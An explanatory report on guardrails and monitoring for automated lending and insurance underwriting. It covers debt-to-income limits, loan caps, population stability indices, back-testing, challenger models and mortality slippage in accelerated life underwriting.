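On its November earnings call, Upstart (2025) reported that its models had responded to economic signals that summer by approving fewer applicants and raising interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. In a press release, Upstart (2025) reported making 428,056 loans in the third quarter and described its platform as "performing exactly as designed". At the second-quarter rate, the same applications would have produced about 69,000 more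 loans.

The signals soon returned to normal. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* quotes Paul Gu, Upstart's chief technology officer, who said the tightening partly reflected real volatility but was also "a function of our model design and sampling variance". An analyst found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Gu's remark supports the conclusion that some of the tightening came from the model rather than the economy, but the company did not say its model had made a mistake, and "overreacts" is the headline's word.

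Upstart has also approved loans that are likely to earn less than the returns targeted when they were made. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) states that this is true of most personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and from the fourth quarter of 2024. The filing compares forecasts with targets and does not establish that drift caused the shortfall. Upstart can measure this shortfall, unlike any income it lost in 2025 by turning away people who would have repaid.

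### Limits, pauses and faster re-testing as substitutes

Managers could have imposed some of the caution that Khoei attributes to underwriters by changing a few hard limits. Cutting the maximum loan-to-value ratio from 110% to 100% would have reduced the largest loan on a $30,000 car from $33,000 to $30,000. If payment holidays had raised scores by about 15 points, the lender could have raised its cut-off by 15. Managers can make such changes without new repayment data, and the changes apply to every application at once, even if the lender has few underwriters. OnDeck, an online small-business lender, did something similar in March 2020 when it stopped lending to certain industries.

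A limit on the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) would have helped less. Someone with $1,800 of monthly debt payments and a recorded income of $5,000 has a DTI of 36%. If their hours are about to be cut, reducing their income to $3,000, their DTI will soon be 60%, but a lender using last month's payslip would still calculate 36%. An underwriter might know that the applicant's employer had just closed half its branches. A rule against lending to anyone in that industry would reject this applicant, but also many others whose jobs were safe.

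A lender that re-tested its model every week in April 2020 would quickly have seen that its applicants had changed, but could not have learned in time how the new borrowers would repay. A 12-month default rate for April's loans was not available until the following April, and even then the gap between automated and human underwriting in Khoei's results was still uncertain. Payment holidays also made early missed payments a less reliable guide than usual to later repayment. Khoei adds that major changes to underwriting rules typically needed approval from the CFPB, but cites no rule that requires it.

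A model that reacts faster may also react to temporary changes. Upstart's model responded within a quarter to signals that then returned to normal. To avoid this, a lender can make its model less sensitive, but the model will then respond more slowly to a real downturn.

A lender needs less information to pause lending than to build a new model. At OnDeck, the share of loans that were behind on payments rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% at the end of March 2020, almost entirely because of borrowers who were one to 14 days late. An automatic suspension based on late payments could therefore have stopped new lending within weeks. But a suspension also stops profitable loans. With the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on each repaid loan and $5,000 lost on each default, a lender whose default rate doubled from 5% to 10% would still earn an average of $400 per loan, and would do better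 to refuse only its riskiest applicants.

The lender would also have to decide when to resume lending. Investors' fears about online lending faded much sooner than repayment records could have been available. One class of notes backed by Kabbage's loans, originally sold at 100, traded at about 6 in early April 2020 and at 90 by mid-July. A lender that waited the usual 18 to 24 months to see how new loans performed would not have resumed until late 2021 or 2022, and it would have had no new loans to learn from unless it had kept making a few.

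## What debt-to-income limits have done to lending and defaults

It is hard to predict how many loans a tighter debt-to-income (DTI) limit will block and how many defaults it will prevent. The best evidence comes from American mortgages, because regulators and large mortgage buyers have set DTI thresholds, changed them and exempted some loans. Economists can compare similar borrowers on either side of a threshold, or before and after a change. Nearly all of these limits apply whether a person or a model makes the decision, so the studies measure how a limit affects ordinary lending and don't directly measure how well it restrains a faulty model.

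### The 43% test

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could afford their payments. The rule took effect in January 2014. A lender that broke it could owe damages, which the CFPB estimated at almost $30,000 if the borrower sued within three years and over $50,000 if the borrower raised the violation in a foreclosure. Lenders could avoid most of this risk by making "qualified mortgages", which the law presumed to be affordable. These required a debt-to-income ratio of 43% or less and a term of 30 years or less, with limited fees and no interest-only or balloon payments.

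A lender could still approve a borrower with a debt-to-income ratio above 43% if it verified eight things, including income, employment and credit history, and accepted the legal risk.

Most of the market was exempt from the 43% debt-to-income limit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control that buy mortgages from lenders, could buy loans above the limit, and those loans still counted as qualified. Loans insured by federal agencies also counted. The limit therefore applied mainly to "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy and made up about 5% of the market in 2014.

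### Loans repriced, moved and lost

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2019) used the exemption as a comparison. It covered about 1.2 million fixed-rate home-purchase loans between 2010 and 2015. The study first compared the change in interest rates on jumbo loans above a 43% DTI to the change on jumbo loans just below it. It also checked whether the exempt loans showed the same pattern, as they would if lenders had raised rates on all high-DTI loans for some other reason.

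Rates on jumbo loans with debt-to-income ratios above 43% rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points relative to other jumbo loans. That adds roughly $640 to $960 in interest in the first year on the average jumbo loan of about $640,000. Lenders added about the same amount at 44% as at 50%, which suggests that they were charging for the loan's legal status rather than the borrower's risk.

The researchers estimated how many jumbo loans lenders would have made without the rule by taking the spread of DTIs among jumbo loans in 2013 and adjusting it for the change among exempt loans in 2014. The same method gave fairly accurate estimates for earlier years, when no rule had changed. For every 1,000 jumbo loans expected above 43%, lenders made about 650. About 200 more were made at 43% or just below, and the remaining 150 were not made at all. The estimated share of loans not made ranges from 9% to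 18%, depending on how far below 43% the researchers looked for loans that had moved.

Some borrowers probably got under the threshold by switching to an adjustable-rate mortgage. In January 2014, lenders calculated the DTI on a typical adjustable loan using an interest rate about one percentage point lower than the rate for a fixed loan. When DeFusco and colleagues included adjustable loans, about a third of the high-DTI loans moved below the threshold and 10% disappeared. Borrowers who switch can meet the limit but face higher payments if interest rates rise, a risk the limit doesn't measure and can lead them to take.

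The higher interest rates cannot explain so many missing loans. The average jumbo borrower above the threshold in 2013 had a DTI of 45% and a loan of $622,000, and would have had to borrow at least 4.4% less to reach 43%. Judging by earlier research on how borrowers respond to interest rates, the extra cost would have led this borrower to borrow at most 0.45% less. Most of the fall in lending must have come from lenders that stopped offering these loans.

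Lenders that relied on brokers or other firms to collect borrowers' documents pulled back the most. The share of jumbo loans made this way fell by about 30 percentage points above the threshold, relative to loans below it. A lender that can't vouch for its income records faces more legal risk. An automated lender that takes its income data from someone else faces a similar risk.

Loans may cluster just below a limit because borrowers made larger down payments or paid off credit cards, or because someone overstated their income. Unusually poor repayment just below the limit would be one sign of trouble, as at the car lender whose underwriters bid too low for risky borrowers just under a loan-to-value threshold. DeFusco and colleagues could not check for this because their default figures came from loans made before the rule existed.

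### Few defaults prevented

Those figures covered loans made from 2005 to 2008, just before and during the crisis. The researchers counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell more than 90 days behind or lost the house within five years. They compared borrowers with similar credit scores and down payments in the same county. Among jumbo loans, those above 43% defaulted no more often than those just below it, except in 2008. Among all mortgages, borrowers with higher DTIs defaulted more often.

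The researchers then estimated the effect of applying the 43% test to the whole market at the time. The five-year default rate for loans made in 2007 and 2008 would have been only about 0.2 percentage points lower. The actual rate for 2008 loans was about 34%, excluding loans that borrowers had paid off early. For every 10,000 such loans, the rule would have prevented about 20 of the 3,400 defaults.

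The effect is small partly because the rule would have moved or removed only about 5% of all loans. If each of those loans became 4 percentage points less likely to default, the overall default rate would fall by 5% × 4, or 0.2 points. When the researchers assumed a much stronger link between DTI and default than they had found, the rate still fell by only 0.7 points. They concluded that limiting the size of the loan relative to the value of the house might prevent more defaults.

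Selective labels are one reason not to conclude that DTI hardly matters. Lenders may have accepted a high DTI mainly from people with savings or secure jobs that the data don't record, so the same DTI could be riskier for an ordinary applicant.

The other reason, which is more important for automated lending, is that the researchers dropped the few loans with DTIs above 50% when they estimated the rule's effect on lending. Their results therefore describe the effect of removing borrowers at 44% or 48% whom lenders had chosen with some care. A guardrail on a model also has to stop a borrower at 80% whom the model rates highly because of a faulty update. The 43% test provides almost no evidence about the value of that protection.

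### A price test in place of the ratio

In December 2020 the CFPB replaced the 43% limit with thresholds based on the loan's price, according to the Federal Register (2020). The lender compares the loan's annual percentage rate, which combines interest and certain fees, with the average rate on similar loans to low-risk borrowers. To qualify, most loans must have a rate less than 2.25 percentage points above that average. If the average is 6.5%, for example, the loan's rate must be below 8.75%.

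Lenders must still verify income and debts and consider either the DTI or the income left after debt payments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB finalizes ability to repay qualified mortgage rules* (2020). But no particular DTI disqualifies a loan. In *Qualified Mortgage Definition under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)*, the CFPB later gave lenders until October 1, 2022 to comply.

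The price test is a poor guardrail for a lender whose model also sets the price, though it may be sensible for the mortgage market, since a high price is often a sign of high risk. If the model wrongly rates a borrower with a DTI of 70% as very safe and offers a rate of 7%, the loan passes because of that mistake. Under the old test, a jumbo loan to this borrower would have failed whatever the model predicted. Investors who buy the loan may notice that the rate is too low, but a lender that keeps its loans doesn't have that check.

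### The limits in mortgage software

Most American mortgages now go through one of two automated underwriting systems, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. Lenders used them for about two thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023, including many they never sold to either company, according to *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025).

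Desktop Underwriter uses DTI both to assess risk and to check whether a loan is eligible. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1* describes these as separate parts of the system. The risk assessment assigns points to DTI and other factors, such as the down payment and credit history, while the eligibility check requires DTI to be under a fixed maximum. An applicant at 48% is below the maximum but may still be turned down if the application has other risks, such as a low credit score.

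The table shows the general limits in the companies' current guides. Fannie Mae's figures come from its *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025). Freddie Mac's come from the guide text in force since February 10, 2026, which Homebuyer.com reproduces in *Freddie Mac Guidelines*.

| | Automated underwriting | Underwriting by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | 50% | 36%, or up to 45% with a good enough credit score and savings |
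| Freddie Mac | No fixed number in the guide; the system judges whether the DTI is acceptable | 36% as a guideline, 45% at most |

Fannie Mae limits debt-to-income ratios for both its software, Desktop Underwriter, and human underwriters, but it allows the software to go higher. If Desktop Underwriter turns down an applicant at 48%, an underwriter cannot override the decision and make the loan eligible for sale to Fannie Mae, because the limit for manual underwriting is 45%.

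Freddie Mac also restricts the reasons for an override. When its system marks a loan "Caution", an underwriter can still approve it by hand, but must justify the decision in writing if the DTI is above 36%. The underwriter can't justify the higher DTI with large savings, a 25% down payment or a strong credit score, because the system has already counted these. The reason has to be something else, such as relatives who live in the house and pay rent.

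Borrowers can sometimes use the rules for calculating DTI to get under a limit legitimately. Freddie Mac lets lenders leave out an instalment debt with ten or fewer monthly payments remaining. Suppose an applicant earns $8,000 a month, has a DTI of 49%, and owes 11 more payments of $400 on a car. If the applicant makes one payment early, the lender can leave out the car debt, which lowers the DTI to 44% although the applicant's finances have barely changed. Borrowers can also take on new debt after approval. Fannie Mae therefore requires the lender to underwrite the loan again if debts or lost income discovered before closing raise the DTI by more than a set tolerance.

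### The jump at 50%

Lenders turn away many more applicants at Fannie Mae's maximum DTI of 50%. The St. Louis Fed's *What 30 Million Applications Reveal about Mortgage Denial Thresholds* (2026) examined applications to buy homes from 2018 to 2024. In 2024, lenders refused about 8% to 10% of applicants at every DTI from 20% to 50%, and more than 80% of those above 60%. The refusal rate jumped by 15 to 17 percentage points at 50%, but rose by less than half a point at 43%, and applications did not cluster below 43%.

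This is consistent with the finding that the 43% test removed many jumbo loans. Jumbo loans were a small part of the market, so even a large effect on them would barely show up among 30 million applications. Most other loans were exempt from the 43% limit until 2022, and after that the limit no longer existed.

The size of the jump at 50% is less certain because the public data put many DTIs into broad ranges, which makes it hard to separate applicants just above 50% from those well above it. *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation* (García and Garriga, 2026) used confidential data and found a jump of 7.5 points, which is probably the better estimate.

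García and Garriga also wrote the St. Louis Fed article, where they suggest that lenders consider the risk above 50% too high whatever the borrower's other strengths. Their paper points instead to Fannie Mae's software, because the jump in refusals appears with that system but not with Freddie Mac's. If borrowers became too risky at 50%, lenders using either system should have become more cautious there. Garriga said in MortgagePoint's *St. Louis Fed* (2026), "Pristine credit or a six-figure income cannot override a blunt software gate". Even among the quarter of applicants with the best credit, refusals rose by four points.

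García and Garriga estimate that the 50% threshold prevents $7.7 billion of conventional lending a year and pushes 40,000 households into more expensive loans. Loans just above the threshold carried interest rates only 0.03 percentage points higher. As with the 43% test, the threshold greatly reduced the number of loans but had little effect on their interest rates.

A DTI limit also becomes stricter when interest rates rise, as the St. Louis Fed's *Failing the Threshold* (2026) points out. Suppose a buyer earns $7,000 a month and pays $1,500 on other debts, property tax and insurance. A 30-year loan of $350,000 costs about $1,476 a month at 3% interest, for a DTI of 42.5%, and $2,329 at 7%, for a DTI of 54.7%. The system refuses the application at 7% even though the buyer's job, debts and chosen house are the same. DTI was the main reason for 35% of mortgage refusals in 2024, up from 29%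 in 2018, according to MortgagePoint.

### When software loosened the limits

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced their first automated underwriting systems in the mid-1990s. Fannie Mae's applied its existing manual rules, while Freddie Mac's used new statistical rules that allowed some borrowers a much higher DTI if they had good credit, a large down payment or plenty of cash. One report from the time mentions DTIs of up to 72%, when underwriters usually stopped at 36%. Lenders mostly used the system of the company they already sold loans to. By comparing the two groups of lenders, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effect of looser rules from the effect of automation.

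Automation alone saved about two days per loan, but the looser rules had a much larger effect. Lenders that adopted Freddie Mac's system increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by 17%. An increase of 4.4 percentage points in these lenders' market share raised local house prices by 1.8% by 1996 and 3.9% by 2000. An earlier study by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found no effect on house prices, but it did not compare individual lenders that adopted automated underwriting systems at different times.

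Lending and house prices in different places also began to move together more closely, because lenders across the country were using the same rules. A single lender cannot see this risk in its own data. If 500 lenders use the same software instead of each setting its own DTI limit, a single change to the limit affects them all within weeks.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale after Fannie Mae made it easier for borrowers with DTIs above 45% to qualify in July 2017. Its purchases of high-DTI loans surged, some private mortgage insurers objected, and Fannie Mae changed its underwriting software again the following March, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Mae Updates DU After Surge in High-DTI Loans* (2018). The maximum DTI is still 50%, so the lasting correction seems to have come from the software's risk assessment.

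Two other studies found that giving underwriting software a larger role increased lending with little effect on defaults. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2023), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, examined borrowers with low credit scores and high debts after a policy replaced purely human underwriting with an algorithm assisted by people. They measured how loans bunched around the policy's DTI threshold and found a large increase in lending but little change in default risk. White and higher-income borrowers gained the most. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a major underwriting system after it dropped restrictions on applicants whose data had been considered unreliable. Approvals rose, with no noticeable effect on credit risk.

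These results suggest that some limits were stricter than they needed to be, but they don't show that the limits would have been useless in a crisis. When house prices are rising, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan. In the 2005 to 2008 data, DTI predicted default more strongly for loans made just before or during the fall in prices.

### Limiting the share of risky loans

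Several other countries cap the share of new lending that can exceed a debt-to-income threshold. New Zealand and Australia divide the borrower's total debt by gross annual income, while Ireland and the United Kingdom divide only the mortgage by annual income. A borrower earning $84,000 a year with a $350,000 mortgage and $30,000 of other debt has a ratio of about 4.5 on the first measure and 4.2 on the second. Unlike the American DTI, neither ratio changes when interest rates rise.

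| Country | Threshold (multiple of annual income) | Share of new lending allowed above it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, from July 2024 | 6 for owner-occupiers, 7 for investors | 20% of each group |
| Australia, from February 2026 | 6 | 20% each for owner-occupiers and investors |
| Ireland, from January 2023 | 4 for first-time buyers, 3.5 for later buyers | 15% of each group |
| United Kingdom, from October 2014 | 4.5 | 15% |

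In July 2025 the UK authorities began to let individual lenders exceed 15%, while aiming to keep the market as a whole at that level. New Zealand and Australia initially set their limits loosely enough that most banks were already within them. These limits are meant mainly to restrain a future lending boom, so it is too early to judge them by their effect on defaults.

A share limit has a clear advantage over a limit on every loan because it lets an automated lender keep collecting repayment data above the threshold. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, a 20% allowance gives it up to 200 high-ratio loans to learn from. The allowance also limits the damage if the model is wrong about those borrowers. If 20% of those 200 borrowers default instead of an expected 5%, the lender has 30 extra defaults, or 3% of the month's loans.

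But the model will usually choose the 200 with the best scores, so they won't represent everyone above the threshold. An applicant's chances also depend on who else applies that month, so someone who would have been approved on the 5th may be refused on the 28th. And because a share limit doesn't rule out any particular loan, the borrower at 80% of income could easily be among the 200 if a faulty model scores them too highly. A lender would be wise to combine the allowance with a higher ceiling that no loan can exceed.

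### A cap on loans decided online

The limits in these four countries apply whether a person or a model makes the decision. A Chinese rule comes closer to targeting automated lending. In July 2020 China's banking regulator capped an individual's online consumer loan from a commercial bank at 200,000 yuan, then worth about $28,000. The rule covers loans that the bank assesses and approves online using data and models, but not loans whose main credit judgement takes place offline. In March 2025 the regulator temporarily allowed up to 300,000 yuan for some borrowers with large, long-term spending needs.

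The Chinese rule also requires banks to set conditions under which a person checks the model's result. The cap therefore applies to online lending in general, including loans that staff have reviewed.

Unlike a DTI limit, a cap of this kind still works if the applicant's recorded income is wrong, because the bank knows exactly how much it is lending. But the cap is the same for every borrower, even though some can easily repay 200,000 yuan and others can't. Like other limits on individual loans, it also leaves total lending uncapped.

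## Scheduled re-testing and random check samples in running systems

A debt-to-income limit or a cap on loan size restricts the damage a faulty model can do, but a lender can stay within all its limits for years without discovering the fault. Staff who overrode the model used to give some warning. Without them, the lender has to check for faults by comparing the model's recent scores and results with what its developers expected.

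### Early and late measurements

The OCC's 1997 guidance called for front-end reports on applications and back-end reports on missed payments and defaults. The front-end reports include applicants the lender refused, because everyone who applies gets a score. The back-end reports are the only direct evidence of whether the predictions were right, but they come late and cover only approved borrowers.

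The OCC also recommended keeping a log, which many banks didn't have, of events that might affect lending. Suppose missed payments jump among loans made in March. If the log shows that the bank began advertising to a new group of customers that month, the advertising may have caused the jump rather than the model.

The OCC's guidance, since withdrawn, tied how often a lender should report to its loan volume. It wanted large lenders to report at least quarterly, if not monthly, but accepted that a small one might need 6 to 12 months or longer to make enough loans for a valid analysis. The statistical reason for this still holds. If 4% of loans default, a lender making 100 loans a month expects four defaults from each month's loans, but about one month in 20 will produce eight or more by chance. A lender making 10,000 loans a month expects 400 defaults, and that number will almost never double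 by chance.

### The population stability index

Lenders usually measure a change in their applicants with the population stability index, which Tiwari used on LendingClub's borrowers. The lender divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants now in each band with the share when the model was built:

Index = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

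Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the developers chose five bands that each held 20% of applicants.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
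| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

No product can be negative, so a rise in one band never cancels a fall in another. But the index doesn't show whether applicants have become better or worse. In the table, scores have gone up, but the index would also be 0.135 if 30% of applicants were in the lowest band and 10% in the highest.

By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 deserves some investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the lender needs a new model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) traces these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis and calls them arbitrary. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that lenders use these cutoffs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

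Those error rates depend heavily on the number of applicants and bands. With ten equal bands and 100 applicants, the index will exceed 0.10 by chance more than a third of the time even if nothing has changed. With 10,000, it will rarely exceed 0.002 by chance. A small lender that follows the custom will therefore often investigate noise, while a large one may ignore a real shift because the index is only 0.05.

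A conventional significance test has the opposite fault, because with enough applicants it detects changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model built on 100,000 customers, half of them men. If a later sample of the same size is 50.5% men, a standard test firmly rejects the hypothesis of no change. The paper suggests measuring the overlap instead, by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the table above, that gives 10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20, or 85%. A manager with no statistical training can understand that 15% of the applicants have moved to other bands.

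Any such measure can mislead if the data change but the risk doesn't. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file. A scorecard that penalises recent credit enquiries will then rate them all as riskier, although their finances haven't changed. It is more dangerous when the risk changes but the data don't. In 2020, payment holidays held credit scores up while borrowers lost their jobs, so a lender's index could have stayed stable while its loans rapidly worsened.

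Shifts can also offset each other. If applicants' incomes fall but their credit histories improve, the average predicted default rate may not change. The lender should therefore compute the index for each characteristic in the model as well as for the total score.

### When the ranking holds but losses double

Once repayment records arrive, the lender can check the model's ranking and its calibration. A model ranks well if borrowers with lower scores default more often. It is well calibrated if its predicted default rates match the actual ones.

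In the OCC's example, the odds at a score of 200 fell from 60 good accounts per bad one to 30, so the share of bad accounts rose from 1 in 61 (1.6%) to 1 in 31 (3.2%). On 10,000 loans at that score, with a loss of $5,000 per default, losses would rise from about $820,000 to $1.6 million. If the odds halve at every score, a measure such as AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, will not change.

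A lender whose fixed cut-off makes every decision needs a model that does more than rank risk correctly, though the OCC says model developers often assert that a model remains valid as long as it does so. At the earlier figures of $1,000 earned per repaid loan and $5,000 lost per default, the lender needs more than five good borrowers for each bad one to make a profit. With odds of eight to one at the cut-off, nine loans there earn $3,000 in total, but if the odds fall to four to one, five loans lose $1,000.

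If the odds double with every 20 points of score, the lender can raise the cut-off by 20 points the same day to restore the old odds at the margin. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted defaults also has to correct the predictions, or it will charge everyone too little.

Raising the cut-off score will not repair a model that no longer ranks borrowers by risk. If borrowers scoring 240 now default nearly as often as those scoring 200, a higher cut-off turns away customers without making the remaining loans much safer. The lender needs a new model, which the OCC expected to take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

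### Back-testing and challenger models

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes in a period that the developers didn't use to build it. If a lender approves 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5%, it expects five defaults. Even if the model is accurate, nine or more will default by chance about 6% of the time. With 10,000 customers, the lender expects 500 defaults, and the actual number will usually fall between about 457 and 543 if the model is accurate. These figures assume that each borrower defaults independently. In a recession many default together, so a bad year can occur even with a good model.

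An accurate prediction of the overall default rate can hide a serious failure to rank borrowers by risk. Suppose a model predicts a 2% default rate for half the borrowers and 8% for the other half, but both halves default at 5%. The overall prediction is exactly right, even though the two groups were equally risky. The FDIC therefore suggested that examiners compare delinquency rates at each score interval.

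Back-testing also can't show that the cut-off is too strict, because refused applicants have no outcomes. A challenger model, a rival that the lender runs beside its existing model (the champion), can help. The FDIC described using a challenger to manage a portion of existing credit card accounts, and a lender can do the same with new applications.

In the safest version, the challenger scores every application and the champion makes all the decisions. The lender learns where the two disagree, but gets no repayment record for applicants whom only the challenger would have approved. To get those records, the lender has to let the challenger decide a random share of applications. Suppose each model would approve 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 5,500 applicants would be approved by both. If the challenger decides a random 10% of applications, it will approve about 600 people, including about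 50 whom the champion would have refused. Those 50 loans provide the kind of evidence that lenders used to get from low-side overrides, without any underwriter's preferences affecting who gets the loans.

The lender still learns nothing about the 3,500 people whom both models refuse. If the developers trained the challenger on the champion's approvals, it may also repeat the champion's mistakes. Approving a small share of applicants at random would sample from everyone, but it would cost more.

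### Unscheduled tests and rollback

Models can fail between scheduled tests, so lenders also need triggers for unscheduled ones. The OCC wanted small-business models built in prosperous times retested when business declined. If a bank took a model into a new market, it had to analyse the model's suitability beforehand or soon afterwards, for instance within three months. A new data supplier, a redesigned application form or an unusual number of missed first payments would also be good reasons to test. These triggers leave the system running while staff investigate, so the lender can make them more sensitive than triggers for automatic suspension.

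Tests can also be too sensitive. If a lender tests 20 characteristics every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 12 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate these and find nothing may check later alarms less carefully.

Early measurements are especially useful for detecting a problem the OCC described in marketing campaigns, where a bank mails an offer to people within a range of scores and those with weaker scores accept it more often than expected. Suppose the bank expected half its new customers to default at a rate of 2% and half at 6%, for an average of 4%. If 80% are from the riskier group, the average is 5.2%, even though the model predicted each group's default rate correctly. A back-test by score would show no error. The stability index for the two groups would be 0.42, well above the usual threshold for action, and the bank could calculate it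 as soon as the replies came in.

If the model is at fault, the lender can change the cut-off, stop lending to certain groups or build a replacement. The OCC also allowed doing nothing if the shift was small and likely to be short. A lender that has just updated its model can roll back to the previous version, but only if it has kept that version, its cut-off and its data connections in working order. Rollback suits a faulty update but won't help much when the economy has changed, because the previous version was built on even older data.

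Rolling back a faulty update doesn't undo the decisions already made. If the update ran for three days at 1,000 applications a day, the lender still holds the bad loans it approved. It could at least run the refused applications through the old model and invite back anyone who should have passed.

### Life insurance without medical tests

Life insurers can't wait for claims data to check their underwriting, because claims may take decades. In accelerated underwriting, an insurer waives the blood tests and medical examination for applicants who seem healthy from prescription histories, driving records and similar data. The *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) asked 24 American insurers about claims on these policies from 2019 to 2021. One reported 14 deaths and another reported eight claims. No insurer can judge its underwriting from so few claims, and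 *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) reported that claims data were still emerging in July 2026.

Accelerated underwriting can still involve a human underwriter. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covered 30 American insurers, about 12% of applications in 2024 were eligible for a decision with no underwriter, and another 47% were eligible for the accelerated route with an underwriter involved. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*, a survey of 27 insurers in the autumn of 2024, found that 11% of applications were accelerated with no human review. On average, the insurers expected to underwrite 49% of their business that way by 2030.

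Insurers check these decisions mainly in two ways. In a random holdout, the insurer selects some of the applicants who qualified to skip the tests, for example every tenth or twenty-fifth, and puts them through full underwriting before making an offer. In a post-issue audit, it sells the policy first and then obtains a doctor's statement or electronic health records.

An audit can work like a late override. Of the 15 insurers in Klein and Li's survey that did audits, five always cancelled a policy if the audit showed they should have declined it, and ten did so in some circumstances. Cancellation may be worse for the customer than an immediate refusal, since they may have given up other cover in the meantime.

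### From misclassification to extra deaths

To find the misclassification rate, the insurer tabulates the automated risk classes against those from full underwriting and counts the cases where they differ. It then weights each difference by how much it matters. The result is mortality slippage, the percentage by which expected deaths exceed what they would be if full underwriting had put everyone in the right class.

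Klein and Li did this with the average findings from 15 insurers' holdouts, using the insurers' estimates for 2022. The mortality weights are based on their own experience and judgement.

| Result of full underwriting | Share of holdouts | Mortality relative to the automated class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better class | 8% | 75% | 6% |
| Same class | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| Worse by up to two classes | 13% | 125% | 16.25% |
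| Worse by more than two classes | 3% | 200% | 6% |
| Undisclosed smoker | 3% | 200% | 6% |
| Declined or postponed | 2% | 600% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 117.25% |

Slippage is therefore about 17%. The 2% of applicants whom full underwriting would have turned away account for 10 of the 17 percentage points, because each one's extra mortality is five times an ordinary applicant's expected mortality. PartnerRe, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), also finds that a handful of such people is often the largest cause of slippage. The estimate depends heavily on the mortality assumed for these applicants, and would fall to about 13% if they had 400% of normal mortality instead of 600%.

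The usual calculation also leaves out healthy-looking applicants whom the new process refuses. *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (Hu and Pickett, 2026) shows that this omission assumes they are ordinary risks. Suppose full underwriting would accept 1,000 people with an average relative mortality of 1. The new process refuses 20 of them and accepts 20 others whom full underwriting would decline, each with a relative mortality of 5. If the 20 newly refused people were ordinary risks, the new group's total mortality is 980 + 100 = 1,080, a slippage of 8%. But the new process may have refused them because it detected an illness that full underwriting missed. If their relative mortality was also 5, the other 980 account for only 900 of the original total, so the new group's total is 900 + 100 = 1,000 and there is no slippage.

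Holdouts can't settle which assumption is right, because full underwriting would accept those 20 people in either case. Only their later deaths could.

A percentage also gives little indication of how much money the insurer loses. In an example from Hu and Kocisak, a 35-year-old non-smoker applies for $250,000 of cover for 20 years, and the accelerated process puts him in the best class when full underwriting would have put him in the standard class. The mistake costs the insurer $69 in today's money. If one applicant in five were misclassified this way, the average cost would be about $14 per applicant, probably less than the cost of a blood test. The same mistake with an older applicant and a larger policy could cost far more. Hu and Kocisak therefore recommend the dollar figure for insurers that mainly want to save on underwriting, and the percentage for those trying to increase sales.

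### What the insurers' checks have found

The largest collection of results is in *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024), which covers more than 33,000 randomly checked people from 30 programmes between 2013 and 2023. The checks confirmed the accelerated class in 81% of cases. Estimated slippage was 12% from holdouts and 15% from post-issue audits, and it was rising in more programmes than it was falling.

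Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a follow-up on the same data, reports that the audits agreed with the accelerated decision more often than the holdouts did (86% against 77%). The holdouts turned up many small differences, such as weight or cholesterol, and were nine times as likely as the audits to find that the applicant deserved a better class. The audits found fewer but more serious differences, because a doctor's records can reveal an old diagnosis or drug use that a blood test won't. But lab tests can catch smokers whom doctors' records miss, because laboratories routinely test for cotinine, a by-product of nicotine, and doctors may not know that a patient smokes. Of more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users in the data, 40% had not admitted using tobacco.

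Klein and Li found the opposite pattern, with average slippage of 15% from holdouts and 9% from audits. Their audit figures came from only six to nine insurers each year, compared with 13 to 15 for holdouts, and they thought the difference was probably due to different companies contributing to each. Seeman and Herzog saw higher slippage from audits even within the same programmes, which makes their result more convincing.

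Holdouts and audits both miss some of the people they most need to check. About 10% of applicants withdrew when an insurer selected them for a holdout, according to a 2022 survey that Seeman and Herzog cite. Suppose an insurer selects 1,000 people and 100 withdraw. After full underwriting, it declines 20 of the remaining 900, or 2.2%. If 20 of those who withdrew were hiding something that would also have led to a decline, the true decline rate is 4%. Audits can miss problems in people who rarely see a doctor, because those people have few medical records.

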